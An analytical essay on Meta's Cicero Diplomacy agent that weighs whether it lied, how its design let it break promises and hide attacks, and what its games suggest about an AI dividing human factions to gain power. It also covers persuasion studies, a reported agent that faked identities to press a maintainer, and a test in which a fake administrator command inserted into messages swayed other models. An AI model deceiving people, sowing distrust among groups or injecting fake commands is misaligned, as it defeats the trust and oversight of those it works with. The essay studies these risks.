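The 2024 games give some idea of how people treat a player they suspect of being a program. Players marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as deliberate lies, and 45 of their messages to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues report these as 3.7% and 0.6% of all the messages people sent. But people wrote to Cicero more than twice as often as to each other, so lies made up about 5.3% of their messages to Cicero and 2.0% of their messages to other people.

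The researchers think people lied to Cicero more because they believed it did not hold grudges. If so, Cicero had lost the protection that anonymity gave it in the league. However, the researchers' software flagged broken promises in only 1.2% of people's messages to Cicero, a slightly lower rate than in their messages to each other. Many of the lies may have concerned friendship or third parties, which the software could not check.

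Cicero still usually won those games, but they are a poor guide to what would happen if six people knew the seventh player was an AI. At most four people could team up against Cicero in each game, and the copies of Cicero were not trying to target each other.

### Cooperation with a known AI

Other experiments have tested more directly how people treat a partner they believe to be an AI. The closest to an alliance game is *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026). In each round, three players had up to two minutes to divide 12 points, and any two could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. Players saw each opponent labelled as a human or an AI, but all 2,234 participants were human. Any difference in treatment therefore came from how people reacted to the label.

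In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18% less per round, or £0.73 compared with £0.88. Others included them in the final agreement slightly less often, in 83.5% of rounds compared with 88.2% for players with the human label. But most of the earnings gap came from worse terms in the deals that included them. For example, when players with the human label faced one opponent of each kind, they opened by offering 3.3 points to the human and 2.4 to the supposed AI.

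The gap did not clearly shrink over ten rounds with the same partners. It was also about the same when the instructions described the AI as acting on a human's behalf, so an AI that openly represents a human faction might face a similar penalty. In Diplomacy, a neighbour might likewise still support a known AI but want more in return.

Conversation may help an AI win people's cooperation even when they know it is an AI. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 234 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, most of them against GPT-5.2, which the instructions identified as an AI. In each round, each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player earned nothing and the other earned 37. People cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds without messages and in 84% with a single chat before play began.

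Chatting before every round made almost no further difference. People who did so with the AI cooperated about eight percentage points more often than those who did so with a human partner, though the difference was only marginally significant. They also seemed to watch the AI less closely. The researchers estimate that 40% of people followed a strategy of always cooperating with the AI, compared with 15% of those with a human partner.

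One weakness of these comparisons is that the researchers ran the games with AI chat at one British university and both comparison groups at another, though they don't expect this to have mattered because the students and procedures were similar. The AI in these games was also an unusually dependable partner, which opened by cooperating at least nine times in ten and rarely defected first. But Cicero would abandon a promised move for a fairly small gain, so opponents who knew it was an AI might have had less reason to trust it the longer they played.

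Earlier findings are mixed. In one experiment that Anwar and Georgalos review, people expected an AI to be as cooperative as a human but still cooperated with it less, and felt less guilty about exploiting it. *When Trust Collides* (2025) also found that a partner's declared identity affected how often people cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma. But a meta-analysis, *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), found no significant difference in how much people trusted the two kinds of partner, either in their behaviour or in their self-reports. A further analysis could not establish that there was no difference in self-reported trust.

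The bargaining game and the prisoner's dilemma each leave out a difficulty that Diplomacy players face. In the bargaining game, people could choose a human partner over an AI, but nobody could break a final deal. In the prisoner's dilemma, players could break their promises, but each had only one possible partner. A known AI in Diplomacy would have to persuade people to rely on a promise it could break, while five human rivals offered them alternatives. A dependable AI might manage this, but neither experiment shows that it could.

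### Testing people without telling them

The obvious ethical objection to Meta's test is that people took part in an experiment without knowing it, giving their time and trust to what they thought was a fellow player. Asking for consent afterwards let them decide whether their conversations could be published, but not whether to have them. The website's general notice gave some warning, but it also mentioned particular game modes with AI agents, which could have led players to think that other games had none.

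The researchers mainly answer that telling players about the AI would have defeated the purpose of the test, and the fact that players hunted the earlier agent supports them. The harm was also probably small, since only a two-hour game was at stake and its players expect some deceit. Bakhtin and colleagues were more cautious about uses outside the game. Before anyone deploys such technology, they want more research on safeguards against manipulation, including rules requiring bots to identify themselves in commercial and political settings.

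Researchers have continued to run undisclosed tests since Cicero. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025) describes a study of Avalon, a game in which a team must identify the players who are secretly against it. An ethics board approved the study, and its 44 participants did not know that they were playing with AI agents. Godazgar and colleagues instead misled people by telling them that some human opponents were AIs.

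Meta could have asked players at the start of the league to accept that some games would include an AI, without saying which ones. Everyone would then have agreed to take part, and players would have had less reason to look for an agent that might not be there. Some would probably have looked anyway, and the league would no longer have tested people who had no idea an AI might be playing.

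## Whether Cicero was honest

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote in *Science* that Cicero reached human-level play while being "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) called Cicero "an expert liar" in their survey *AI Deception*.

People disagree about whether Cicero was honest partly because a Diplomacy player can mislead a neighbour in several ways, and not everyone would call all of them dishonest. Suppose France promises to support an English move to Belgium, then attacks England instead. If France was already planning the attack when it made the promise, it stated a false intention. If it meant to give the support and later changed its mind, it broke a sincere promise. France might also promise nothing and withhold its plan by talking about Italy until the turn ends. Or it might invent a fact, such as an offer from Germany.

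### What Meta claimed

Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's developers, made a bolder claim on Twitter in 2022, writing that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab" and that "all its messages correspond to actions it currently plans to take". In the body of their paper, Park and colleagues quote only the words about backstabbing and take them to mean that Cicero would not attack its allies. The rest of the post suggests a narrower claim, that Cicero would not promise one thing while planning another. Lewis did not say how long the plan would last. But Diplomacy players call any attack on a partner a stab, whatever the attacker intended when making the deal, so his wording encouraged the broader reading.

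Even the narrower claim is too strong. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans. Its promises about later turns were also based only on predictions of what a human might do, not on plans of its own.

The team's tests give a rough idea of how often Cicero contradicted its current plan. In the test of the intent check, 2% of messages contradicted the plan, and the check missed about a third of those. If drafts in the league were similar, about one in every 100 messages that passed the check would have contradicted Cicero's plan. That is slightly more than one per game, or around 50 over the 40 games. Because the test had so few cases, the true number could easily be half or double that. A program with this record could fairly be called largely honest, though a critic could still find dozens of false statements in its messages.

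However, false statements were probably more common in messages to players Cicero was planning to attack, which is when a false promise does the most harm. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that hostile plans sometimes gave the language model intents unlike those in its training data, because people rarely tell a neighbour honestly that they are about to attack. The model therefore had few examples of such messages to imitate.

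### The promise to England

Park and colleagues searched the game records that Meta released. Their main examples come from one game, in which Cicero played France and finished first with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

The preprint by Park and colleagues and the version published in the journal *Patterns* in 2024 describe the central example differently. In the preprint, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. In the journal version, Cicero told England it would support a move from the North Sea to Belgium, but attacked England in Belgium at the end of the turn.

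The journal version is stronger evidence because it includes both a specific promise for the current turn and the order that broke it. Cicero's intents contained only orders, so they could not represent a conditional promise to defend England against an invasion. The language model must have produced that promise without a matching commitment in the plan.

Park and colleagues call the example premeditated deception. They argue that Cicero can't have changed its mind, because it made the alliance with England only after planning the attack with Germany. But this doesn't follow, because Cicero recalculated its plan every time it sent or received a message. A plan to attack England could have given way to a plan to support it, and then returned a few minutes later. The sequence of messages shows what Cicero had already agreed with Germany, but not which orders it was planning when it wrote to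 England.

A less flattering explanation is that Cicero planned to attack all along, the language model wrote a false promise, and the check failed to catch it. This seems at least as likely as two changes of plan within a turn, since the language model was least reliable when Cicero's plans were hostile. The intent behind the message to England would settle the question by showing whether Cicero planned to give the support when it sent the message.

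Neither explanation requires Cicero to have planned the deception as a person might. Its planner could not aim to win England's trust, but it could exploit it. Once England had read the promise, Cicero predicted England's orders from the conversation and chose the attack that would do best against them. The value filter could also favour a false promise over a draft that put England on its guard. The word "premeditated" therefore fits the sequence of messages better than it fits anything we know the planner calculated.

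Park and colleagues also claim that repeated deception helped Cicero win the game. That may be true, but Cicero might have beaten England with German help anyway, and one game can't show whether the deception made a difference. The journal version mentions two more examples of premeditated deception in its supplement. The evidence lacks a count of the promises Cicero made and the share it kept. In The Conversation's *AI systems have learned how to deceive humans*, Park and Goldstein called Cicero "a master of deception", which implies more skill than a few selected examples can establish.

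### Agreements that Cicero dropped

Other examples involve agreements that Cicero may have intended to keep. In the same game, playing as France, it agreed with England to create a demilitarized zone between them, but soon proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England. In a different game, recorded on video, Cicero played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge University researcher, drew attention to this case on Twitter.

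Cicero's design makes such reversals unsurprising. It could agree to a demilitarized zone when its orders for that turn respected the zone, without planning to respect it on the next turn. Even within a turn, it would break a promise that most people would have kept if doing so raised its expected score by about 0.4 points.

People also break promises they seem to have meant. In one of the 2024 games run by Wongkamjan and colleagues, Germany asked France to keep Burgundy clear. The human playing France agreed, marked the message as truthful, and then moved to Burgundy. The researchers count this as a broken commitment. They also treat an unannounced change of plan as deception, because the other player may still be relying on the old plan.

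The main weakness in Lewis's standard is that it covers only whether a message matched Cicero's plan when it was sent. A partner needs to know whether the promise still holds when the orders take effect. No rule required Cicero to tell a partner that its plan had changed, and the value filter could reject a draft that did so. A promise made honestly early in a turn could therefore leave England with a false belief by the end of it. If a person changed their mind and kept quiet while a friend acted on their promise, most of us would call that dishonest, even if everything they had said was true at the time.

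When Russia asked Cicero, which was playing Austria, why it had attacked, Cicero began its reply with "To be honest" and said it had thought Russia would "take the guaranteed gains in Turkey" and stab Austria. This could have been the real reason, since Cicero's planner did estimate what Russia was likely to do. But the language model that wrote the reply received planned orders as its intent, not the calculation behind an earlier attack. Even if the answer was correct, it was probably a plausible guess at what a player in Austria's position would say.

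### The invented girlfriend

Cicero's best-known false statement was about its absence from a game rather than its moves. A technical failure had taken Cicero, playing France, offline for ten minutes. When a human player asked where it had been, Cicero replied, "I am on the phone with my gf." Emily Dinan, a member of Meta's team, posted the exchange on Twitter.

Cicero had invented a fact, which a change of plan could not excuse. Park and colleagues suggest that the message may have increased the player's trust by making Cicero seem human. In an appendix to the preprint, they make the stronger claim that Cicero sent it because its goal was to win the game by building trust.

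The idea that Cicero made up the phone call to build trust is hard to reconcile with its design. The planner had no representation of a phone call or a girlfriend. The language model had learned from people, who sometimes have to explain a slow reply, and it produced a similar excuse, which the list of blocked phrases did not catch. If Cicero had been trying to build trust, we would expect it to make up personal details more often when it had more to gain from them. Park and colleagues give no evidence of that.

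The message helped conceal that Cicero was a program. Meta had decided not to tell league players about the AI, so the researchers are mainly responsible for the concealment, whatever produced this excuse.

### Meta's response and what Cicero learned

When the journal version appeared in May 2024, Meta did not contest the claim that Cicero had deceived people. In a statement quoted in *AI systems are already deceiving us* (2024), an AFP news report, the company called Cicero "purely a research project" and said that its models were trained only to play Diplomacy and that Meta had no plans to use the research in its products. In the quoted remarks, the company did not defend the original claim that Cicero was honest or offer another interpretation of the games.

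Meta could have challenged Park and colleagues' claim that the company trained Cicero on a "truthful" subset of its data. Only the labelling model used that subset, while the model that wrote Cicero's messages also learned from people's lies. Park and colleagues cite the training as evidence that Meta tried to make Cicero honest, and they conclude that AI systems can unexpectedly learn to deceive even when people try to make them honest.

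Cicero also couldn't have learned to send deceptive messages through self-play, because self-play involved no messages. The design made Cicero's messages match its current plan, but did little to make it keep its word when the plan changed. An agent built this way will break some promises without having learned that lying is useful.

Park and colleagues suggest that Meta could have studied cooperation through collaborative games instead. Partners in those games have less reason to betray each other, so a program would have less opportunity to learn betrayal. But such games couldn't have tested whether a program can win the trust of rivals, which was much of the reason for choosing Diplomacy.

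### Which of these were lies

The preprint's appendix gives two philosophical definitions of lying. Under the traditional definition, a liar says something they believe is false, intending the listener to believe it. Roy Sorensen has proposed a broader definition that leaves out the intention, so that speakers lie whenever they assert something they do not believe. Park and colleagues also describe an honesty standard for AI systems that requires a system's output to match its internal representation of the world.

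| What Cicero did | A lie under the traditional definition? | A lie under Sorensen's definition? | Did the output match its internal state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised support while planning an attack | Only if it intended to deceive | Yes | No |
| Promised support, then changed its plan | No | No | Yes, when it made the promise |
| Kept quiet about an attack | No | No | It made no statement to compare |
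| Invented a girlfriend | Only if it intended to deceive | Yes | It had nothing to match |

The table treats Cicero's plan as Cicero's belief about what it will do. Park and colleagues defend this description with functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by the role it plays, not by what it is made of. On some versions, a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its behaviour. Other versions also require internal representations with the right features.

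Cicero is an easier case than a chatbot under either version. Its plan was a list of orders that researchers could read, and it acted on the latest list when the turn ended. It therefore seems reasonable to say that Cicero intended to attack Belgium. Saying that it intended to deceive England is a stronger claim, because Cicero would have to have been aiming to influence what England believed. Cicero predicted England's orders but had no separate estimate of England's beliefs.

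Park and colleagues try to avoid the problem by defining deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs to achieve something other than the truth. This definition does not require the deceiver to have beliefs or goals. It could cover all four kinds of behaviour in the table if Cicero's behaviour produced false beliefs often enough. In the journal version, Park and colleagues concede that "systematic" is subjective and that the definition is more a guide than a consistent test.

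Silence about attacks may fit this definition better than the claim about a girlfriend does, because the value filter systematically withheld Cicero's plans from its victims. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* cites Cicero as an agent that learned to hide information without an explicit model of its opponent. That description isn't quite accurate, because the filter predicted how the recipient would respond to each draft message. Still, few Diplomacy players would expect a neighbour to announce an attack, so it's debatable how often silence alone gave anyone a false belief.

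Cicero could mislead people without intending to, under Park and colleagues' own definition of deception. They nevertheless write that it made a commitment it "never intended to keep", which can't be established from the messages. England faces the same attack whether Cicero planned to deceive it, changed its plan or wrote the wrong message.

### How often people thought Cicero lied

Wongkamjan and colleagues asked players in their 24 games to mark every message they received as true or a lie. Players marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies (1,005 of 6,960), compared with 7.1% of messages from other people (162 of 2,276).

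These figures measure how much people suspected Cicero, not how much it lied. Players also labelled their own messages, and they marked 45 of those they sent to other people as lies. The recipients caught only five of these. They also marked 157 other messages from people as lies, though the senders had not.

Experts who read a sample of messages from four games rarely agreed with the players either.

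| Players' labels | Messages players marked as lies | Of these, messages experts judged to be lies | Lies identified by experts that players had not marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| On messages they sent | 75 | 3 | 13 |
| On messages they received | 289 | 5 | 7 |

The low agreement on sent messages is surprising, since the senders should have known when they were lying. Wongkamjan and colleagues asked players to label anything they felt was deceptive, including hints about alliances and false claims about third parties, which an outsider may find hard to recognise. Some players also made promises sincerely and broke them later, so an expert could see a lie where the sender had honestly reported none.

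Nobody could ask Cicero to label its own messages in the same way, but the researchers recorded its intents. They could have tested Lewis's claim directly by comparing each message with the intent behind it. Instead, they relied on the software that flagged fewer broken promises by Cicero than by people. That software raised many false alarms. The comparison also divides broken promises by all messages, not by the number of promises, so a player who sends more small talk will seem more reliable.

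Even so, Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people were more deceptive than Cicero, which is hard to reconcile with calling it an expert liar. Players may have mistaken some of its errors for tricks, since an offer that makes no sense on the board can look like a trap.

### Punishing broken agreements

A program that keeps its promises can lose to one that exploits them. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, studied this problem in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, using programs that played Diplomacy against each other. The programs exchanged formal contracts instead of written messages, and no people took part.

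The team tried two kinds of contract. Under a peace contract, two players agreed not to attack each other's units or enter each other's supply centres that turn. Under the other, they agreed on exact orders for all their units. When contracts were binding, programs that could make peace won up to 1.56 times as often as programs that couldn't negotiate, and programs that could agree on exact orders won up to 2.49 times as often. An honest exchange of plans can therefore help even rivals, because it lets them coordinate.

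The researchers then introduced programs that could break their agreements. The more sophisticated version assumed that its partner would keep the agreement, simulated various moves, and chose the one with the highest expected value. It won two to three times as often as programs that always kept their agreements. Cicero chose its moves in a similar way, but allowed for the fact that its partner might break the agreement too.

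Kramár and colleagues tested two defences. Some programs refused to make any more agreements with a player who had broken one. Others punished the offender for the rest of the game by choosing moves that maximized

V(own) − α·V(offender)

Here V is a player's estimated probability of winning. The team set α to 1, so a punishing program would lower its own chance of winning by one percentage point if doing so lowered the offender's by more than one. When most players punished broken contracts this way, the programs that broke contracts won less often than the punishing programs.

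Betrayal could still help a program win against opponents that punished it. The team built another program that kept its contracts until the immediate gain from breaking one was large enough and the other players were too weak to retaliate effectively. The researchers adjusted both thresholds to help it win as often as possible against six punishing opponents. The resulting program kept 99.8% of its peace contracts and 99.7% of its contracts for exact orders. When it broke a peace contract, it typically did so around turn 82, in games that lasted an average of 101 turns, and it won 53% of those games. Overall, it won only 1.7% more often than the programs it faced.

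The defence may also be hard to sustain. Punishing another player can hurt the punisher, especially when many players break agreements, so programs that learn from experience might stop punishing. Kramár and colleagues suggest that repeated games against the same opponents could give players more reason to cooperate.

The league hid usernames, so Cicero's opponents could not recognise it from earlier games or know whom it had betrayed in them. If they could, some might rule out an alliance before Cicero made an offer. Keeping most of its promises might not prevent this, since players in the 2024 games were more suspicious of Cicero than of each other.

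A later agent could protect its reputation better by estimating how particular partners would retaliate. It might then keep its promises for much longer and find allies more easily. But Kramár and colleagues' most successful contract-breaker also kept its contracts almost always, and it did so because its opponents could still punish it.

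## What Cicero's games show about an AI among rival human groups

Cicero began each league game on roughly equal terms with its rivals, and no rule required anyone to help it. Its human rivals, who were also competing with one another, still supported its units, and on average it finished well ahead of them. The most one could infer is that an AI could gain power over people without an army or a fortune. It would need several groups that distrusted each other, and something to offer each of them.

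Park and colleagues come closest to this reading. They classify Cicero's play as manipulation and later warn that AI systems may use deception to expand their control over economic decisions and increase their power. But they don't discuss an AI that plays human factions against each other, and Cicero is only one of their many examples of deception.

In 2022, a forum commenter on *Human-level Full-Press Diplomacy (some bare facts)* thought Cicero won by proposing plans that helped both sides and then mostly following through. A contributor to *Meta AI announces Cicero*, a LessWrong discussion from the same week, suggested that expert-level Diplomacy might not require much backstabbing.

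If they were right, making AI systems honest would not remove the worry about factions. A group that gets a good deal from an AI has less reason to abandon the AI than one it has tricked, and the deal may still leave everyone else worse off.

### The sceptical reading

The opposing view is that Cicero played a short game as an equal, with its identity as an AI hidden, and won largely through precise moves. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that it relies on strategy and has yet to prove itself in persuasion or alliance building. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis wrote in Communications of the ACM that game theory had given Meta a head start on a circular problem, in which a player's best move depends on what the others will do, which depends on what they expect the player to do. Toby Walsh stressed in The Conversation that Diplomacy is a simplified and abstract game.

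The forums had sceptics too. The contributor who doubted the need for backstabbing saw no new techniques in the paper and concluded that Diplomacy was slightly easier than they had thought. In *On the Diplomacy AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that people should expect breakthroughs like this one to involve someone working out why a particular version of a problem is easier than it looks. One of his readers was frightened mainly by Meta's willingness to build such a system and describe it as cooperation, rather than by Cicero's ability to deceive in itself.

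The sceptics have the better evidence about Cicero's persuasion, since its suggestions to people succeeded about half as often as other people's did, and fewer of its supports matched a partner's move. But a game against Diplodocus, a program that plays without exchanging messages, shows that winning through good moves and winning over allies can overlap.

In *AI Finds A Way*, Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, describes playing Austria against Diplodocus, which was playing Italy. Early on, Diplodocus moved into one of his home centres. Players would normally treat that as an act of war. Diplodocus then built two fleets and repeatedly supported Zijlstra's units when they didn't need it, which he took as an offer to work together. He began cooperating and left himself slightly exposed, and Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

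This is one player's recollection of one game, and Diplodocus may have had no plan to win him over. But Zijlstra says he changed his behaviour and explains why, which makes this a clearer case of recruiting an ally than most in Cicero's record, even though Diplodocus sent no messages.

### How the league differed from a contest among factions

Neither reading settles how much would carry over to a conflict outside the game. That depends on at least seven conditions.

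| Condition | Cicero's league games | An AI among human factions |
|---|---|---|
| Strength at the start | Equal, or nearly so | Possibly much weaker or much stronger |
| Interests of the others | Opposed, because the total score is fixed | Partly shared, including an interest in survival |
| The AI's identity | Hidden | Hidden or known |
| Time | Eight game years at most, then a fresh start | No fixed end, and reputations can last |
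| Enforcement | None | Laws and institutions |
| Available actions | A known list, with all orders public after each turn | Open-ended and often secret |
| Number of AIs | One | Possibly many copies |

The first two conditions matter most because they determine whether the others would combine against the AI and whether they could stop it if they did.

### Three neighbours, or all six

A player who starts with three units cannot survive if enough of the others unite. If three neighbours with three units each attack together, the defender can place one unit in each of its home centres, but two attackers can dislodge each defending unit. Once they are close enough to attack, six of the nine attacking units are enough to take all three centres.

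The defender could have two of its units support the third, but this helps very little because the supporting units would have no support themselves, and an attack on either would cancel the support it gives. If the neighbours take even one centre by the end of the year, they will have ten units to the defender's two. If all six rivals unite, they start with 19 units against three, or 18 against four if the victim is Russia, which is more than they could use at once around a single country.

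Like every player, Cicero therefore depended on the others not uniting against it. The league's sum-of-squares scoring gave them reasons not to unite. Suppose that all seven players would otherwise finish level, with 14.3% each, but some of them eliminate one player and share its centres equally. The results would be as follows.

| Who takes part | Each attacker's score | Each bystander's score |
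|---|---|---|
| Nobody | No attackers | 14.3% |
| Three neighbours | 21.3% | 12.0% |
| All six rivals | 16.7% | No bystanders |

Three neighbours gain seven points each by attacking together, but the other three players lose more than two points each and so have a reason to help the victim. An alliance of all six gives each member only 2.4 points, and it would be hard to hold together because any three members could do better by leaving and attacking somebody else.

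The rules thus divided Cicero's rivals before it sent any messages. Human groups facing an AI that threatened all of them would have a stronger reason to unite than those rivals had. They would all lose if the AI took control, and a group could benefit from stopping it without taking anything from the others. This is probably the best reason to expect an AI to find fewer allies outside the game than Cicero found in Diplomacy.

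A shared interest helps only if people recognise it. Cortés's local allies did not see him as the main threat. Diplomacy players also misjudge threats. According to Zijlstra, Diplodocus often played Germany with a navy, which left its border with France badly defended. Most people playing France did not attack, because they thought a Germany with so many fleets was no threat to them.

A betrayal can make the danger from an AI easier to see. After Cicero attacked Russia in the game on video, the person playing Russia told Cicero it was "obviously a threat to everyone". Park and colleagues quote the message as evidence of betrayal, but it is also the argument Russia would need to rally the other players against Cicero. They don't report whether anyone else acted on it.

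Diplomacy provides much less evidence about an AI that starts with a large advantage. A player with 12 centres may be comfortably ahead, but the others still have up to 22 units between them. Even at 17 centres, one short of victory, a player only equals the rest combined. The game ends when the leader takes an 18th centre and outnumbers the others by 18 to 16. In a takeover, people would most need to know what the AI would do after that point.

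A large advantage could help or hurt an AI's search for allies. The AI could offer partners more, threaten them more credibly and manage with fewer of them. But everyone else would have an earlier warning than Cicero's opponents did, because Cicero looked like one of seven similar players for much of the game.

### Identity and reputation

Cicero probably got more help in the league than a known AI would, because its identity was hidden. In no-press games, players who knew an agent was present tried to hunt it down, and people in the bargaining experiment offered less to opponents labeled as AI. But an AI outside the game might also hide its identity, particularly if it dealt with people only by text.

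Secrecy also put Cicero at a disadvantage, because players who didn't know it was an AI couldn't choose it as a partner for its skill at planning. A faction that was losing to its rivals might want a capable AI on its side and be willing to accept the risks, much as a weak country may invite in a powerful ally. The league offers no evidence on how often people would make that choice.

The short, anonymous games also let Cicero keep using tricks that would have stopped working in a longer relationship. Zijlstra reports that when Cicero was planning something a player would dislike, the value filter sometimes rejected every draft message, so Cicero sent nothing. If Cicero still aimed to work with that player on the next turn, it would often apologise and say it hadn't seen their message in time to change its orders.

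The language model had probably picked up this excuse from people who had gone quiet. Zijlstra says it worked surprisingly well. Players often accepted the move as an honest mistake and carried on cooperating, while Cicero kept the better position it had gained. But it worked only if Cicero didn't use it repeatedly with the same person.

In the league, Cicero could use the excuse on six people in one game and start the next with a clean record, even if some of the same people were playing. Groups that dealt with it for years would notice the pattern, but they would also have to share what they noticed. An AI that holds thousands of private conversations could use the same excuse once in each, and it might take a long time for anybody to realise it was an excuse.

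The lack of a fixed end date could make an AI a better ally but also a more exposed one. With no final turn, it would have future cooperation to lose for as long as it needed cooperation. People might have good reasons to trust it during that time and still be wrong to rely on it afterward.

### Laws, secrets and copies

Nobody enforces promises in Diplomacy, which is often taken as a reason alliances should be easier outside the game. DeepMind's experiments partly support this, since binding contracts helped the programs that could make them. If courts could hold both sides to an agreement, a group might deal with an AI it would otherwise distrust.

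But besides enforcing agreements, institutions can forbid them, investigate the people involved, seize property or order a company to shut down its servers. An AI seeking power would have to avoid these institutions, win them over or defeat them. Cicero faced no such obstacle, because Diplomacy has no party beyond its seven players that can step in and stop the game. Institutions offer less protection if the rival groups are governments, which may have no higher authority over them.

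Cicero's main strength, planning, would be the hardest to transfer because it depended on fixed rules and self-play. A political conflict has no complete list of legal moves and no agreed score, and nobody can replay it to find out which choices work. Cicero's average score of 25.8% is therefore weak evidence that an AI could plan well in such a conflict.

The same rules limited what Cicero could offer. It could promise a move, a truce or information, but it couldn't pay anyone, write software for them or threaten to publish their secrets. A general-purpose AI would have far more to bargain with.

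All orders in Diplomacy become public when the turn ends, so a betrayed player finds out within minutes. Outside the game, actions can stay secret, so an AI could help two enemies at once, and neither might find out for months. The AI would also have more trouble checking whether its human partners were keeping their agreements.

Finally, Cicero played alone rather than in a team with copies of itself. Three copies with a common goal would start with nine or ten of the 22 units, and four would have a majority before the first move. The 2024 games included several copies, but each played for its own score, so those games are not evidence of how a team of copies would perform.

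A team of copies could also back up each other's stories, with one reassuring France while another warned Germany. But they would share weaknesses, so people who had learned how one copy behaved would know something about all of them, and one careless message could expose the whole team.

### Using a quarrel and starting one

An AI can divide people by using a conflict they already have, or by creating one between groups that would otherwise have left each other alone. Cicero used existing conflicts. When it agreed with Germany to attack England, for example, the rules had already made those two countries rivals, so Cicero only had to find a plan that suited Germany.

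Cicero was not built to plan how to turn other players against each other, because its intents did not include what one player should think of another. Unplanned remarks from its language model may still have started fights, but nobody has measured this. Wongkamjan and colleagues looked only for moves that the sender had suggested, so they would have missed a rumour that led Germany to attack France with moves the sender had not suggested.

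A better measure would start with pairs of players who both planned to leave each other alone. Researchers could randomly block an AI's messages to some of these pairs and see whether players in the other pairs attacked each other more often. They would also need to read the AI's messages, since one player might attack the other simply because of a better offer.

Talking about third parties seems to be part of how successful people play Diplomacy. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label eight negotiation tactics in games between people, including sharing information about a player outside the conversation. It then compared how much each player used a tactic in a game year with how many centres the player gained.

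All eight tactics correlated with larger gains, but none strongly. The correlation was 0.24 for discussing moves, 0.20 for building rapport and 0.18 for sharing information about others. A correlation of 0.18 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in gains. Eventual winners also used the tactics more often than losers with the same number of centres, so the pattern isn't only due to large powers having more to discuss.

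These figures suggest that a model trained to imitate good players would learn to talk about neighbouring powers, whether or not anyone intended it to. They don't show that sowing distrust works, because sharing information includes accurate warnings as well as rumours, and a player who is already doing well may find more people willing to talk.

Cicero's inability to plan new quarrels is only mildly reassuring, since an AI could often find enough existing ones. The ability to create quarrels would matter most if people had already united against the AI, because it would then have to break up an alliance whose members had good reason to stay together.

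### What later systems can do

*Democratizing Diplomacy* reports a test of language models in that position. The researchers set up a game in which all six other powers regarded Turkey as an enemy, then gave the model playing Turkey one round of negotiation to improve those relationships. They instructed it to turn the other powers against each other or towards Turkey, and to try a different approach with each. Cicero's intents could not represent this kind of task.

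The researchers tested each model as Turkey, running each of six persuasion methods 20 times. Lies and sincere apologies worked noticeably better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. In the sixth method, Turkey inserted a fake administrator's command for the recipient to obey. This worked about as often as the best of the other methods and improved the ratings more than twice as much.

A person would probably not fall for the fake command, which shows why games among AIs cannot measure how an AI would do with human allies. Mistral-Small, a fairly small model that may be unusually easy to influence, played all six hostile powers. The test also counted any relationship better than "enemy" as a success. It did not record whether the other powers turned on each other or changed their orders, so the models may have improved Turkey's image without breaking up the alliance.

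The full games are also relevant to another of Cicero's limits, its failure to plan relationships. A power's relations with its neighbours typically worsened as its forces grew, as one would expect if players were uniting against the leader. OpenAI's o3 was an exception. It usually built a large military, yet the other powers still rated their relations with it favourably. The researchers suspect that these friendships also held o3 back by making it reluctant to take territory from its allies.

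The models were often unreliable partners. In a smaller set of games, automated judges found that four models broke between 35% and 51% of their promises on average, and that they broke promises to support another unit most often. Some of these failures may have been due to incompetence, because the models often wrote invalid orders and had particular trouble with support orders. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do considerably better. The researchers leave games against people to future work.

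Newer agents can also act outside a fixed list of moves. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute was testing an agent with open internet access on a cybersecurity task. The agent created fake identities to press a software maintainer into approving malicious code, but the maintainer refused, according to the institute's *Incident Report* (2026).

The clearest change since Cicero is in one-to-one persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and researched them in advance.

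The debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a chat on an unrelated topic did, and the AIs moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When 43 of the debaters came back after practising against the AI that had beaten them, they still lost by about four points. In the final experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.

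The AIs' advantage came largely from speed and volume. They wrote almost 300 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held an AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Cicero also partly made up for weak suggestions by sending more of them, but newer models can also fill each message with arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and that people were poor at noticing which persuaders had made things up.

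Five to ten months later, the AIs' influence on people's opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence had become too small to detect. An AI might need to change someone's mind only once, at the right time, to win a vote or get a door opened, but it would probably have to keep talking to its allies to hold an alliance together for a year.

These experiments also leave out what makes recruiting a faction difficult. Each person heard from one persuader, with no rival to contradict it, and lost almost nothing by agreeing. They had little reason to ask what the AI's own goals were. A group deciding whether to side with an AI would hear from its own members and its enemies, some of whom might also be using AIs.

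If every side had an equally persuasive AI, the advantages might cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this would still give leverage to whoever builds and controls the systems, who could decide what the models will and won't argue for. The same reasoning applies if the systems have a goal of their own. Rival groups could each believe they had a capable adviser on their side while all taking advice from copies of the same AI.
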